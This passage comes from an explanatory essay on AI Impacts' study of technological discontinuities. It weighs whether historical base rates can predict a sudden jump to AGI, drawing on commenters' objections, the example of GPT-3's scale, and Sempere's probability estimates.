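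AI Impacts also uses the base rate to answer particular arguments for a leap to AGI. Some people argue that a developer with one such system could quickly make a huge number of copies. The group replies that the same is true of almost every product, especially software, but a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse. Others argue that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm that somebody will discover all at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities have been rare. It replies similarly to the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself, arguing that feedback loops are common but seldom run fast enough to dominate everything else.

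Another argument is that some abilities may be at a high level when they first appear. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, with no series of tiny aeroplanes before it, and the first AGI might likewise start with a high value on some important new metric. AI Impacts thinks that an important new ability would also cause a jump in something people already measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

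The reasoning in all these replies is that if the proposed cause often produced leaps, history should contain more of them. This is reasonable, but it requires a record that could have shown such leaps in technologies like AI. Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and the one for image recognition is very short. The ten-year threshold is also far too high for current AI. At the recent pace of METR's time horizons, ten years of progress is 33 doublings, or about a ten-billion-fold gain.

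A commenter on Sempere's article imagined a secret American project that had spent about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI developers were then increasing their use of computing power, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead. The commenter was arguing that a large discontinuity in spending was unlikely, but the same calculation shows that a project 10,000 times larger than any other would not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' method.

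Someone who had examined 50 technologies commented on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* that the base rate for big discontinuities was much higher than the 5 per cent that participants kept mentioning. Sempere's 12 out of 50 would be 24 per cent. The two sides may have meant different things by a discontinuity, so the figures do not necessarily contradict each other.

Other critics reject the comparison with past technologies altogether. A reader of Korzekwa's article on major advances argued that what mattered about the atomic bomb was that physics allowed an explosive about a million times as energy-dense as chemical ones. Nobody could have learned that from a graph of earlier explosives, and the reader thought a graph of past technologies was no better as a guide to AGI. The reader is right that knowledge of the mechanism should outweigh a base rate. But physicists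 could calculate the possible gain from nuclear energy in advance, and nobody can do that for intelligence, so a base rate is still a useful starting point.

A commenter on Sempere's article argued that a historian with enough archives and variables can make almost anything look continuous. The commenter thought it would be better to ask instead whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, as European ships were for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the study had not worked that way. Radar, for example, improved through several versions during the Second World War, but it counted as a discontinuity because progress was so fast, and German submarines became much less effective as a result. The commenter's question is still a good one for governments, but it concerns surprise and readiness, which a performance series does not measure.

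People also disagree about whether a sudden increase in spending should count as technological progress. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest earlier model had 17 billion. One commenter saw GPT-3 as continuous progress because its accuracy at predicting text followed a known relationship with model size. Sempere was surprised that anyone had spent so much so soon. Both can be right, since the commenter was talking about performance for a given size and Sempere about size at a given date.

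Sempere raised the estimated chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point from the general rate of about 10 per cent to 30 per cent for AI. If AI has one at all, Sempere put the chance at perhaps 2 per cent a year. Sempere described these estimates as a judgement from forecasting experience, not a calculation, and added that they might apply only while humans do the research. AI systems now do some of that research, so the historical frequencies are a weaker guide than they were in 2020.
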